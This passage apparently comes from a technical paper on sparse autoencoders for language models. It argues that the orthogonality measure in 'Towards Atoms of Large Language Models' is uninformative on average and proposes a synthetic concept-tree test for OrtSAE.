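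*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) measures overlap by $d_i^\top S\, d_j$, with $S = (DD^\top)^{-1}$, after rescaling each direction to length 1 under this measure. It reports that sparsity leads SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to learn directions that are approximately orthogonal under this measure, while strict orthogonality is unattainable. However, because $S$ is computed from the dictionary itself, any dictionary of two independent directions in a plane is exactly orthogonal under this measure, including $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. In a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, if all directions have the same length under this measure before rescaling, their average squared overlap always equals the Welch minimum. A low average is therefore uninformative, though a lack of large individual overlaps would still be informative.

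A more direct test would use synthetic data in which related features overlap by a known amount, such as the concept tree from the previous section. Comparing the learned directions with the true ones would show whether OrtSAE recovers unrelated features but its penalty pushes siblings too far apart, even if the fit barely changes.
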